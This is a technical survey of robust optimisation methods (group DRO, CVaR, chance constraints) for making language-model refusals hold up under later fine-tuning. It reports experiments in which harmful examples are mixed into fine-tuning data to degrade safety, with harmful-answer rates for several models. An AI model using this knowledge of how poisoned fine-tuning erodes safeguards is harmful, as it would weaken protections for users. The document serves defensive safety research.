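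The remedy was to stop the models from fitting the training data perfectly, which is a form of regularization. One way is to add a penalty $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large weights. For the image networks they raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other way is early stopping. They trained the image networks for a single pass over the data, or epoch, where the unregularized runs had taken 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. They trained BERT for 3 epochs where it had taken 20. These were the worst-group accuracies on new examples:

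| Data set | ERM, no added regularization | ERM, strong penalty | Group DRO, strong penalty | ERM, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 21.3% | 84.6% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | – | – | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A model that cannot fit every training example has to get some wrong, and the objective now determines which. Under the strong penalty, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the rare group's training examples on Waterbirds, while group DRO correctly classified 97.5% of its worst group's. Most of group DRO's accuracy on that group carried over to new photographs. With early stopping, average accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points.

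The rise from 6.7% to 86.0% on Waterbirds overstates the benefit, because early stopping had made ERM much worse. Compared with the best ERM result in the table, group DRO with early stopping gained 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. These gains are still large, but the smallest is again on the language task. Only early stopping made group DRO work for the language model. Sagawa and colleagues also tried seven penalty strengths on BERT, from 0.01 to 10, but stronger penalties left worst-group accuracy the same or lowered it.

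Regularization also left some groups overfitting more than others. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to new examples in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that grows as the group gets smaller:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

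Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the experimenter chooses. With $C = 2$, the adjustment adds 0.2 to the loss of a group of 100 examples and 0.02 to that of a group of 10,000. The smaller group then counts as the worse one until its training loss falls 0.18 below the larger group's. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ worked best, and $C = 4$ favoured the small groups so much that the large ones did worse.

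Using this adjustment on safety data means assuming that the smallest groups need the most help. That assumption is reasonable for overfitting, but the language results of Hawkins and colleagues suggest it may be wrong for later fine-tuning.

### The theorem behind the overfitting

Zhai and colleagues proved that the problem extends well beyond group DRO. Their result covers generalized reweighting, which includes any method that trains on a weighted average of the examples' losses, even if the weights change at every step. ERM, inverse-frequency weighting and group DRO all belong to this class, as does CVaR, which trains on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. Under certain assumptions, all of these methods produce the same model as ERM, or nearly the same one.

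The reason is easiest to see for a linear model, whose prediction for an input $x$ is $\langle \theta, x \rangle$, the sum of the input's features multiplied by the model's weights. With a squared loss, each training step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \left( \langle \theta^{(t)}, x_i \rangle - y_i \right) x_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer for example $i$ and $q_i^{(t)}$ is that example's weight at step $t$. Every step adds some multiple of each training input to $\theta$. The example weights affect the size of the multiples, but the total movement is always a combination of $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one such movement fits all the examples. Any method that brings the training loss to zero must therefore end there, whatever weights it used on the way.

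Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and is trained on two examples with inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The correct answer to both is 1. With a step size of 1 and example weights of 0.5 each, one step takes the parameters to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. With example weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it takes them to $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$. After 50 steps, the first run is almost exactly at $(1, 1, 0)$ and the second is at about $(1, 0.995, 0)$, so the weighting makes a large difference early on and almost none by the end.

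Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They trained a linear model by ERM, inverse-frequency weighting and group DRO, and all three methods converged to the same weights. They also proved that a weak penalty does not help. If a wide network with a penalty still gets its training loss below a small number $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unpenalized ERM by order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the digit experiment, the three methods still reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 10 separated them but kept the training loss from reaching zero.

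### Which premises hold in refusal training

Neither Sagawa and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues studied refusals, so whether the theorem applies to refusal training has to be inferred from how that training usually works.

The theorem requires more parameters than training examples, and refusal training easily meets this condition. Alssum and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 examples. Even counting every word of every answer as a separate example would give perhaps a million examples. Many developers train only a small set of added weights, but even these usually number in the millions.

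It also requires a linear model or an extremely wide, fully connected network. Refusal training does not meet this condition because language models have a different architecture and a limited width. Their loss is also a log probability, not a squared error. For similar losses, Zhai and colleagues proved the unregularized result only for linear models. The argument does not extend to wide networks because such a loss reaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and the linear approximation then no longer holds. Fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained model's weights only a little, so a linear approximation may be more accurate there than in training from scratch, but this is an analogy, not a proof. Failing to meet the condition gives little reassurance that group DRO will not overfit, since ResNet50 and BERT do not meet it either and group DRO overfitted on both.

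The most important premise is that training continues until the error is zero. A few epochs of refusal training may or may not come close to this. If the safe answers are varied and explain their reasons, the loss will probably stay well above zero, and the group weights can still affect the result. If most of the answers begin with the same sentence, the model can learn that sentence so quickly that the loss on the words that decide whether it refuses may be close to zero in every group after one epoch. A model that has already been through safety training may have a near-zero loss on those words from the start.

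One more technical premise is that each example's weight settles at a value above zero. For group DRO, this depends largely on the previous premise. Once every loss has vanished, the group weights stop changing. If one group's loss stays above the rest, the other groups' weights shrink towards zero and the premise fails.

Group DRO is therefore most likely to differ from ERM in short training runs on varied answers. The BERT result is the closest evidence, since group DRO gained nothing after 20 epochs but about 12 points after 3. A developer can check for overfitting by recording each group's training loss. If all the losses are close to zero at the end, group DRO has probably produced much the same model as ordinary training would have. Early stopping does not guarantee an improvement, and Zhai and colleagues point to benchmarks of real applications in which methods of this kind did not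 significantly improve on ERM even with it.

In the linear case, the final model depends on the starting point and the training examples, but not on the example weights. This suggests writing new safety examples for a fragile category, since putting more weight on existing ones changes only how training reaches the same solution. It also suggests using a better starting point, such as a model pretrained on more data. For classifiers, Zhai and colleagues also recommend changing the loss function itself, for instance by requiring the model to classify examples from small groups by a wider margin.

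The linear case also gives a rough picture of later fine-tuning. A downstream run starts from the safety-trained weights and can move them only along combinations of the downstream inputs. It overwrites what the model learned about the part of a safety prompt that overlaps with those inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. The more a fragile prompt has in common with the customer's data, the more of any advantage from group DRO would be lost on it. This fits the finding by Hsiung and colleagues that refusals held up better when the safety data was unlike the downstream data. Real networks are not linear, so the linear case is a reason to test for this pattern, not evidence that it exists.

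### Unstable weights and two remedies

Group DRO can also go wrong earlier in training, because the group weights respond to noisy estimates of the losses. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their method updates the weights gradually, which is steadier, but each update still relies on one example or a small batch. They guarantee convergence only for convex losses. Their bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, but grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Dividing the safety data into twice as many groups would therefore require at least four times as many steps to keep the same bound, even if every label were correct.

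Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, met these difficulties with modern language models. Their task was to label messages between patients and clinicians with nine kinds of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision. The two most common kinds made up over 65% of the labels, while the rarest had only 26 examples. Each graphics processor handled three examples at a time, so most groups were missing from any given batch. They describe four faults in standard group DRO:

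- Every group always keeps some weight, including those that the model has already learned.
- A single unusual batch can shift the weights sharply.
- The weights can become extreme when they are used to scale the loss on individual examples.
- The weights must add up to 1, so raising a hard group's weight lowers everyone else's.

Their method, STaR-DRO, changes the algorithm at each of these points. It keeps a running average of each group's loss, so that one batch has less influence, and divides these averages by their mean over the groups in the batch. It then updates the group weights with a different formula, which can set the weight of an easy group to exactly zero. Finally, it turns each group weight $q_g$ into a multiplier for the loss:

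$$m_g = 1 + (U-1)\left[\frac{G q_g - 1}{G-1}\right]_{[0,1]}^{\gamma}.$$

Here $G$ is the number of groups, $U$ is the largest multiplier allowed, $\gamma$ controls how steeply the multiplier rises, and the brackets limit the fraction to between 0 and 1. A group with an equal share of the weight or less has a multiplier of 1. If $U = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, the weights from the refusal example (0.16, 0.19 and 0.65) would give fraud and malware a multiplier of 1 and privacy a multiplier of about 6.

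This only partly protects the easy groups, because the method divides the total loss in each batch by the sum of the multipliers. An easy example therefore keeps its full influence only in batches without a hard one. In a batch with one example from each category, fraud and malware would each contribute about 12% of the weight, less than their original 16% and 19%.

Fodeh and colleagues trained each model for three epochs and started the reweighting in the second. The table gives the F1 score for the nine kinds of communication. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds.

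| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

Standard group DRO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the three smaller models and slightly better on the largest. STaR-DRO gained between 1.1 and 2.2 points on three models and nothing on the smallest. These scores cover all the messages, but a worst-group method may reasonably give up some overall accuracy to help its worst group, so the losses in individual groups are a fairer test. On the 70B model, STaR-DRO lowered the loss in all nine groups compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and halved it in one of the harder groups, from 0.496 to 0.247. Standard group DRO also lowered the group losses on that model, but by much less.

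These results show that whether group DRO helps or harms a language model can depend on the details of the algorithm. They are weaker evidence that STaR-DRO would help with refusals, because labelling messages is a different task and nobody fine-tuned the models again. The method also adds several settings that a developer would have to tune.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, studied a simpler remedy, which is to penalize group weights that stray too far from equal. With $K$ groups, the objective becomes

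$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{q}\; \left\{ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) - \nu\, D\!\left(q, \tfrac{1}{K}\right) \right\}.$$

The term $D$ measures how far the group weights are from equal, and $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The group weights that solve the inner maximization are then proportional to $e^{L_g/\nu}$.

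In the refusal example, a penalty of $\nu = 1$ gives weights of 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49, the same as one update of standard group DRO. Halving the penalty to $\nu = 0.5$ gives 0.16, 0.19 and 0.65, the same as two updates. If the losses stayed the same, standard group DRO would keep moving the privacy weight towards 1, while the penalized weights would not change. If the privacy loss fell, its penalized weight would also fall once the maximization had caught up, because the penalized weights depend only on the present losses. A very large $\nu$ gives an equal average over the groups, and as $\nu$ approaches zero the objective becomes ordinary group DRO.

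This remedy has more theoretical than experimental support. Cao and colleagues proved that their algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best possible worst-group loss, but only for a single artificial neuron and under assumptions about the data. They also used the penalized weights to set the mix of text for further pretraining of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. Average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.87%, against 48.91% with an existing reweighting method. About two thirds of that gain came from a single task, a set of yes-or-no questions, and the average doesn't measure worst-group performance. They present the experiment as an illustration, not a full test.

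### Preference data and imperfect groups

Developers often train models on preference data, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of group DRO for such data. For each group, the loss measures how far the model is from favouring the better answer, and the algorithm raises the weight of groups with high losses much as before. Ramesh and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved loss and accuracy for the country where the model did worst, and narrowed the gaps between countries. The researchers caution that it offers little advantage when the groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that helping the worst group often lowers average performance. Their prompts also included the group's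 identity, which people who send harmful requests are unlikely to supply.

All these methods need someone to assign the training examples to groups, and for fragile refusals the right groups are not obvious. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO with imprecise groups by repeating the CelebA experiment without gender labels in training. They grouped the photographs by hair colour, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant features such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO can therefore work with imprecise groups if some of the labels closely track the real difference. Lipstick is a good proxy for gender in photographs of celebrities, but harm categories may be a much poorer proxy for whatever makes a refusal fragile.

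## Worst-case training without groups: the tail of the losses

Instead of choosing groups, one can train on the examples that currently have the highest losses. These should include examples of any kind of request the model handles badly, even if nobody has labelled that kind.

### The average of the worst losses

The standard objective of this kind is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as

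$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta}\left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta; z) - \eta)_+\big] \right\}.$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all of them, and $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. The best $\eta$ is the loss that a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples exceed. Training can adjust $\eta$ along with the model's weights, so it doesn't have to sort the whole data set.

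Suppose the safety data are the 1,000 harmful prompts from the earlier example, where the model refused 931 of 950 common prompts and 20 of 50 rare ones. Suppose also that the loss is 0.1 on every prompt the model refuses and 2 on every prompt it answers. The average loss is only 0.19, but the average on the rare prompts is 1.24. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the tail holds 50 examples, the 49 failures and one refusal, and CVaR is 1.96. At least 30 of those 50 examples are rare prompts, so rare prompts get about 60% of the training weight, compared with 5% under ERM.

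CVaR is never lower than the loss of a group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. If group $g$ has share $p_g \geq \alpha$, then for any threshold $\eta$,

$$L_g \;\leq\; \eta + \mathbb{E}_g\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big] \;\leq\; \eta + \frac{1}{p_g}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big] \;\leq\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big].$$

The first step replaces negative differences with zero. The second adds the examples outside the group, which cannot lower the total, and the third uses $p_g \geq \alpha$. The inequality holds for every $\eta$, including the one that minimises the right-hand side, so $L_g \leq \text{CVaR}_\alpha$. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives this bound as a corollary of a more general result. A developer who lowers CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ therefore limits the training loss of every group with at least 5% of the examples,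 including overlapping groups and groups that nobody has named. The developer only has to guess the size of the smallest group worth protecting.

The idea of protecting unknown groups this way goes back to *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, by Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018). They were concerned about services such as speech recognition, where users with a minority accent get worse results, leave, and supply even less data for the next round of training. Their objective squares each loss's excess over the threshold, and they proved the same kind of bound for it. They tested it on a program that suggested the next word of a tweet, and used crowd workers' ratings to simulate the program's use over time. Median satisfaction among users typing tweets in African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the program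 rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction with tweets in standard English fell slightly.

Duchi and Namkoong placed both objectives in one family and studied the trade-offs of this protection. In their simulations, the robust models did somewhat worse on average and better on rare or shifted data. CVaR gives a tighter limit on the worst group's loss than the squared version does.

### The price of a small tail

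The bound weakens for groups smaller than $\alpha$. If losses are never negative, a group with share $p_g$ below $\alpha$ has a loss of at most $(\alpha / p_g)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha$. For a group with 1% of the data and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is five times CVaR, which is little protection. To cover such a group, the developer has to set $\alpha$ near 0.01. Only 50 of 5,000 safety examples then contribute to the gradient at a given moment, and with batches of ten, only about one batch in ten includes any of them. The gradient becomes noisy, and the model trains repeatedly on a few examples that it could memorise.

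The limit can be loose even for large groups. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that it is tight when losses within a group are similar, and loose when a group with a low average loss contains a few very high ones. In the refusal example, 19 of the 50 examples in the tail are common prompts. If the failures were spread evenly over all categories, CVaR would be high even though no category stood out.

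The examples with the worst losses also include some that are wrong. Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of such examples on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. They trained a small network on 5,049 records and measured accuracy for four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Training on CVaR or on the squared version gave lower accuracy than ERM, both on average and in the worst group, and accuracy fluctuated during training. They then removed the 200 records that an ERM model fitted worst, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, both tail methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM was barely affected, but the tail methods did much worse.

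The same fault could do direct harm in refusal training. If an annotator has marked a compliant answer to a harmful prompt as safe, a model that refuses the prompt will give that answer a low probability. The prompt-answer pair then has a high loss and lands in the tail, so CVaR would train the model hardest on such pairs, which teach it to comply with harmful prompts.

*DORO* addresses this by discarding a small fraction of the highest losses in each batch and taking the tail of what remains. This improved accuracy and stability on the original COMPAS records. But losses alone do not distinguish a mislabelled example from a member of a rare group on which the model performs poorly, and if the group is smaller than the discarded fraction, the filter may remove all of it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also criticises the algorithm for lacking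 a convergence guarantee, and shows that the filter fails in a simple case of estimating an average from contaminated data.

Other examples are in the tail because they are hard for any model. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) reports that CVaR on the ordinary log loss made models concentrate almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories, even where they could hardly improve. The paper subtracts a baseline loss for each topic, so that the objective measures how far the model falls short of what is achievable. A baseline would also help with safe answers whose loss is high only because they are long or varied. For later fine-tuning, the obvious baseline is the loss on the same example before the fine-tuning began.

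### Limiting the number of damaged examples

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use this baseline in a defence for whoever runs the downstream fine-tuning. For safety example $i$, they measure the degradation

$$\Delta_i(\theta) = \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the safety-trained model. A positive value means that fine-tuning has made the safe answer less likely. Nobody has to predict which examples are fragile, because the training run reveals them as they degrade.

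An ordinary defence would keep the average degradation below some limit $\mu$. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that this permits frequent failures. For any threshold $\tau$ and any share $\alpha$ with $\alpha\tau < \mu$, that share of the examples can degrade by slightly more than $\tau$ while the average stays within $\mu$, provided the rest do not degrade at all. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, for example, 9% of the safety examples could each degrade by 1.1 and the average would be 0.099.

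They therefore limit how many examples may cross the threshold. This is a chance constraint:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i(\theta) > \tau\} \;\leq\; \alpha.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $\tau$ and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a function that is never smaller and that training can follow. In their experiments this is a ramp, which gives the constraint

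$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + \beta(\Delta_i(\theta) - \tau),\, 0\big) - \alpha \;\leq\; 0.$$

The ramp rises from zero at $\Delta = \tau - 1/\beta$ to 1 at the threshold and keeps rising beyond it. A larger $\beta$ makes it steeper. Because the ramp is never below the indicator, any model that satisfies the new constraint also satisfies the original one.

At each step, the method computes the direction that would best reduce the task loss and checks what it would do to $g$. It leaves the direction alone if $\nabla g \cdot d \leq -\kappa g$, where $d$ is the direction and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that meets this condition:

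$$d = -\nabla L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \left(\frac{-\nabla g \cdot \nabla L_{\text{task}} + \kappa g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\right)_+.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, task training alone would move them by $(1, 1)$, and $g$ rises only with the second weight, so that $\nabla g = (0, 1)$. With $\kappa = 1$ and the model exactly at the limit ($g = 0$), the corrected movement is $(1, 0)$, which keeps the part of the task training that does no damage. If the model is below the limit ($g = -0.5$), the movement is $(1, 0.5)$. If the model is already over the limit ($g = 0.2$), the movement is $(1, -0.2)$, which undoes some of the damage. With exact gradients and very small steps, a model that starts within the limit stays there. Real training estimates both gradients from small batches, so it can overshoot the limit. Each step takes about twice as long as in ordinary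 fine-tuning.

### Results with half the data harmful

Entesari and Fazlyab tested three models. They first trained each one on 5,000 prompts with answers that annotators had marked as safe, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, 500 of them harmful. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer to 700 new harmful prompts was harmful. The harmful score is the share of answers with an estimated probability above 0.4. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over three runs.

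| Model and task | Harmful score before | After, no defence | After, chance constraint | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, film reviews | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, news topics | 35.0% | 54.5% | 34.0% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, maths | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, film reviews | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
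| Qwen-3.5-9B, news topics | 54.6% | 67.2% | 53.6% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, maths | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news topics | 78.6% | 91.5% | 78.5% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The method kept the harmful score within one point of its starting level in all nine cases, while undefended fine-tuning raised it by 11 to 29 points. The method reduced accuracy only slightly on reviews and news, but in maths the smallest model improved less than half as much as it would have without the method.

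However, the starting levels were poor. The first stage had raised the harmful score from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama, perhaps because an answer that annotators mark as safe need not be a refusal. The Llama model whose behaviour the method preserved already gave harmful answers to almost four in five harmful prompts.

Some defences that do not target the tail did about as well on the harmful score. SafeLoRA edits the weight changes after fine-tuning to keep them in line with earlier safety training. Its harmful score was within about 2.5 points of the chance constraint's on Qwen-3.5-4B and lower on Qwen-3.5-9B. However, it learned less maths, scoring 13.5% on Qwen-3.5-4B compared with 26.7% for the chance constraint.

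A fairer test of a tail method is the harm probability that only the worst tenth of the test prompts exceed. Entesari and Fazlyab report this 90th percentile for the Qwen models:

| Model and task | Before | After, no defence | After, SafeLoRA | After, chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, film reviews | 0.738 | 0.890 | 0.721 | 0.726 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, news topics | 0.738 | 0.901 | 0.726 | 0.732 |
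| Qwen-3.5-4B, maths | 0.738 | 0.945 | 0.720 | 0.780 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, film reviews | 0.781 | 0.898 | 0.771 | 0.836 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, news topics | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.777 | 0.822 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, maths | 0.781 | 0.947 | 0.760 | 0.857 |

The chance constraint was much better than no defence, but SafeLoRA had the lower figure in all six cases. The gaps on the smaller model are within the variation between runs, and those on the larger model are somewhat bigger. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the 90th percentile rose above its starting level in all three tasks while the harmful score barely moved, so the worst answers got worse with little change in how many answers were harmful.

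The appendix's more detailed results for Qwen-3.5-4B are mixed. At the 95th percentile, the chance constraint was slightly ahead of SafeLoRA on reviews and news (0.827 against 0.840, and 0.831 against 0.837) but behind on maths (0.876 against 0.826). Its clearest lead over SafeLoRA was at the median (0.272 against 0.298 on reviews), although a tail method should help most in the tail.

A further experiment shows that controlling the loss does not guarantee refusals. Entesari and Fazlyab also applied their method to models that had been through the safety training stage of *Antibody*, another defence. These models started with much lower harmful scores, of 20.4%, 22.4% and 42.6%, but fine-tuning under the constraint raised the scores by between 12 and 22 points. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the loss on the safety data does not fully capture the extra safety, and note that they had not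 retuned the threshold for these models.

They also varied the poison ratio on Qwen-3.5-4B from 5% to 50%. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the harmful score stayed between 31% and 34% with the constraint, but rose from 42.5% to 54.6% without a defence. The constraint still lowered maths accuracy at the 5% ratio, to 39.5% from 66.5% without it. SafeGrad, which removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with a safety gradient, reached 62.3%, with a harmful score only about three points higher than the constraint's. No run used entirely harmless data, and the results do not include over-refusal.

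### What the main setting does

The main experiments used $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. With these values the threshold cancels out of the ramp:

$$\max\big(1 + 10(\Delta - 0.1),\, 0\big) = \max(10\Delta,\, 0).$$

The constraint then becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\Delta_i,\, 0) \;\leq\; 0.005.$$

This is a limit on an average. Unlike the constraint that Entesari and Fazlyab criticise, it does not let an improvement on one example offset damage to another. But an example that has degraded by 0.01 has the same weight in the gradient as one that has degraded by 3, so this setting does not concentrate training on the worst cases.

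The constraint still limits the tail because the budget is so small. By Markov's inequality, if the average of a non-negative quantity is at most $\mu$, at most a fraction $\mu/\tau$ of the cases can exceed $\tau$. Here that fraction is $0.005/0.1$, or 5%, the same share that the chance constraint allows. The proof that a small average permits frequent failures applies only when $\mu$ is larger than $\alpha\tau$. An average constraint therefore gives the same guarantee as the chance constraint if it counts only damage and $\mu$ is at most $\alpha\tau$.

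Any model that satisfies the ramp constraint also has $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\Delta) \leq \tau$, which follows from setting $\eta = \tau - 1/\beta$ in the formula for CVaR. In the main setting, the worst 5% of examples can therefore degrade by at most 0.1 on average. The main setting fixes $\eta$ at zero, so every degraded example contributes to the gradient, whereas true CVaR training would move $\eta$ up to the 95th percentile and use only the examples above it.

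The small batches make the constraint even stricter. Each safety batch holds ten examples, and the correction may start once their degradations add up to more than 0.05. A single example degrading by 0.06 exceeds that limit, although the chance constraint would allow one in twenty to degrade by any amount.

The hyperparameter tests, on Qwen-3.5-4B and film reviews, give some evidence on whether more attention to the tail would help. Lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 1 moves the foot of the ramp from 0 to $-0.9$, so that nearly all examples count equally, including most of those that have improved. This is the closest of the tested settings to a plain average, and it improved the tail, lowering the 90th percentile from 0.707 to 0.676 and the 99th from 0.930 to 0.902. But the change also makes the constraint much stricter, requiring the average safety loss to fall at least 0.85 below its starting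 value. This amounts to further safety training during the fine-tuning, which may be what helped.

Only one tested setting, $\tau = 0.2$ with $\beta = 10$, ignores mild degradation, counting an example only once it has degraded by more than 0.1. This setting had the highest harmful score (35.0%) and the highest 90th percentile (0.723) of the five thresholds tested. However, it also had a looser limit, and the differences are about the size of the variation between runs in the main experiment. The results therefore do not show that focusing on the tail is harmful, though they also give no sign that it helps.

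Entesari and Fazlyab replaced the gradient correction with a more common method that adds the constraint to the loss and adjusts its weight during training. With this method, the harmful score was about the same on reviews, two points higher on news and eight points higher on maths. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a strict limit on damage to the safety data, and some from the way the limit is enforced. The part that comes from attention to the tail is unknown and may be very small. Testing the same gradient correction with an ordinary average and an equally strict budget would settle this, but they did not do so.

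### Entropic risk

A different choice of function would give more weight to the worst cases. Entesari and Fazlyab note that the indicator also lies below the exponential $e^{\beta(\Delta - \tau)}$. Using it in place of the ramp turns the constraint into a limit on the entropic risk of the degradation:

$$\rho_\beta(\Delta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta \Delta_i}\right) \;\leq\; \tau - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

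Entropic risk is a smooth compromise between the average and the maximum. It approaches the average as $\beta$ approaches zero and the maximum as $\beta$ grows. Suppose 19 of 20 safety examples are unchanged and one has degraded by 1. The average is 0.05. Entropic risk is 0.08 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.70 with $\beta = 10$, while CVaR at 5% is 1.

Each example's weight in the gradient is proportional to $e^{\beta \Delta_i}$. With $\beta = 10$, an example that has degraded by 0.3 gets about seven times the weight of one that has degraded by 0.1. The KL-penalized version of group DRO that Cao and colleagues studied weights groups by the same rule, with $1/\nu$ in place of $\beta$, so entropic risk is in effect that method with every example as its own group. Every example gets some weight, so the gradient fluctuates less than CVaR's, but a mislabelled example with a very high loss can dominate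 it even more than it would dominate CVaR's.

The exponential would also have needed different settings. With $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the right-hand side of the constraint is about $-0.2$. An unchanged model has an entropic risk of zero, so it would break the limit before fine-tuning began. The starting model satisfies the constraint only if $\beta$ is at least 30. Entesari and Fazlyab used the ramp in their experiments, so they did not test the exponential, which does emphasise the worst cases.

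### The tail over sampled answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth. This creates a second kind of tail, over the possible answers to a prompt, and some methods that also use CVaR are aimed at that one. Suppose that model A complies with every harmful prompt one time in ten, while model B always complies with a tenth of the prompts and never with the rest. Both have an average harm of 0.1, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ the measures differ:

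| Measure of harm | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth of prompts, by average harm | 0.1 | 1 |
| Worst tenth of answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 1 | 0.1 |
| Worst tenth of all answers, pooled | 1 | 1 |

Model B is the one with a fragile subgroup, and only the first measure identifies it. The second measure matters more when people can ask the same question many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that rare harmful answers will occur when a model receives billions of queries a day. It estimates their probability for a given prompt by sampling from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then reweighting the results to match the original.

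*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trains on the pooled tail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a separate model scores them. Training starts on the whole batch, so that the model also learns from good answers, then gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring fraction $\alpha$. Because each batch contains only one answer per sampled prompt, the method cannot distinguish a difficult prompt from an unlucky answer when the score is low.

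They tested this mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without abuse. On the most negative reviews, the average sentiment score was −0.44, against −1.16 with ordinary reinforcement learning, though results varied a lot between runs. Scores on the most toxic openings also improved, from 1.69 to 2.06 in one data set and from 2.56 to 2.83 in another. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.

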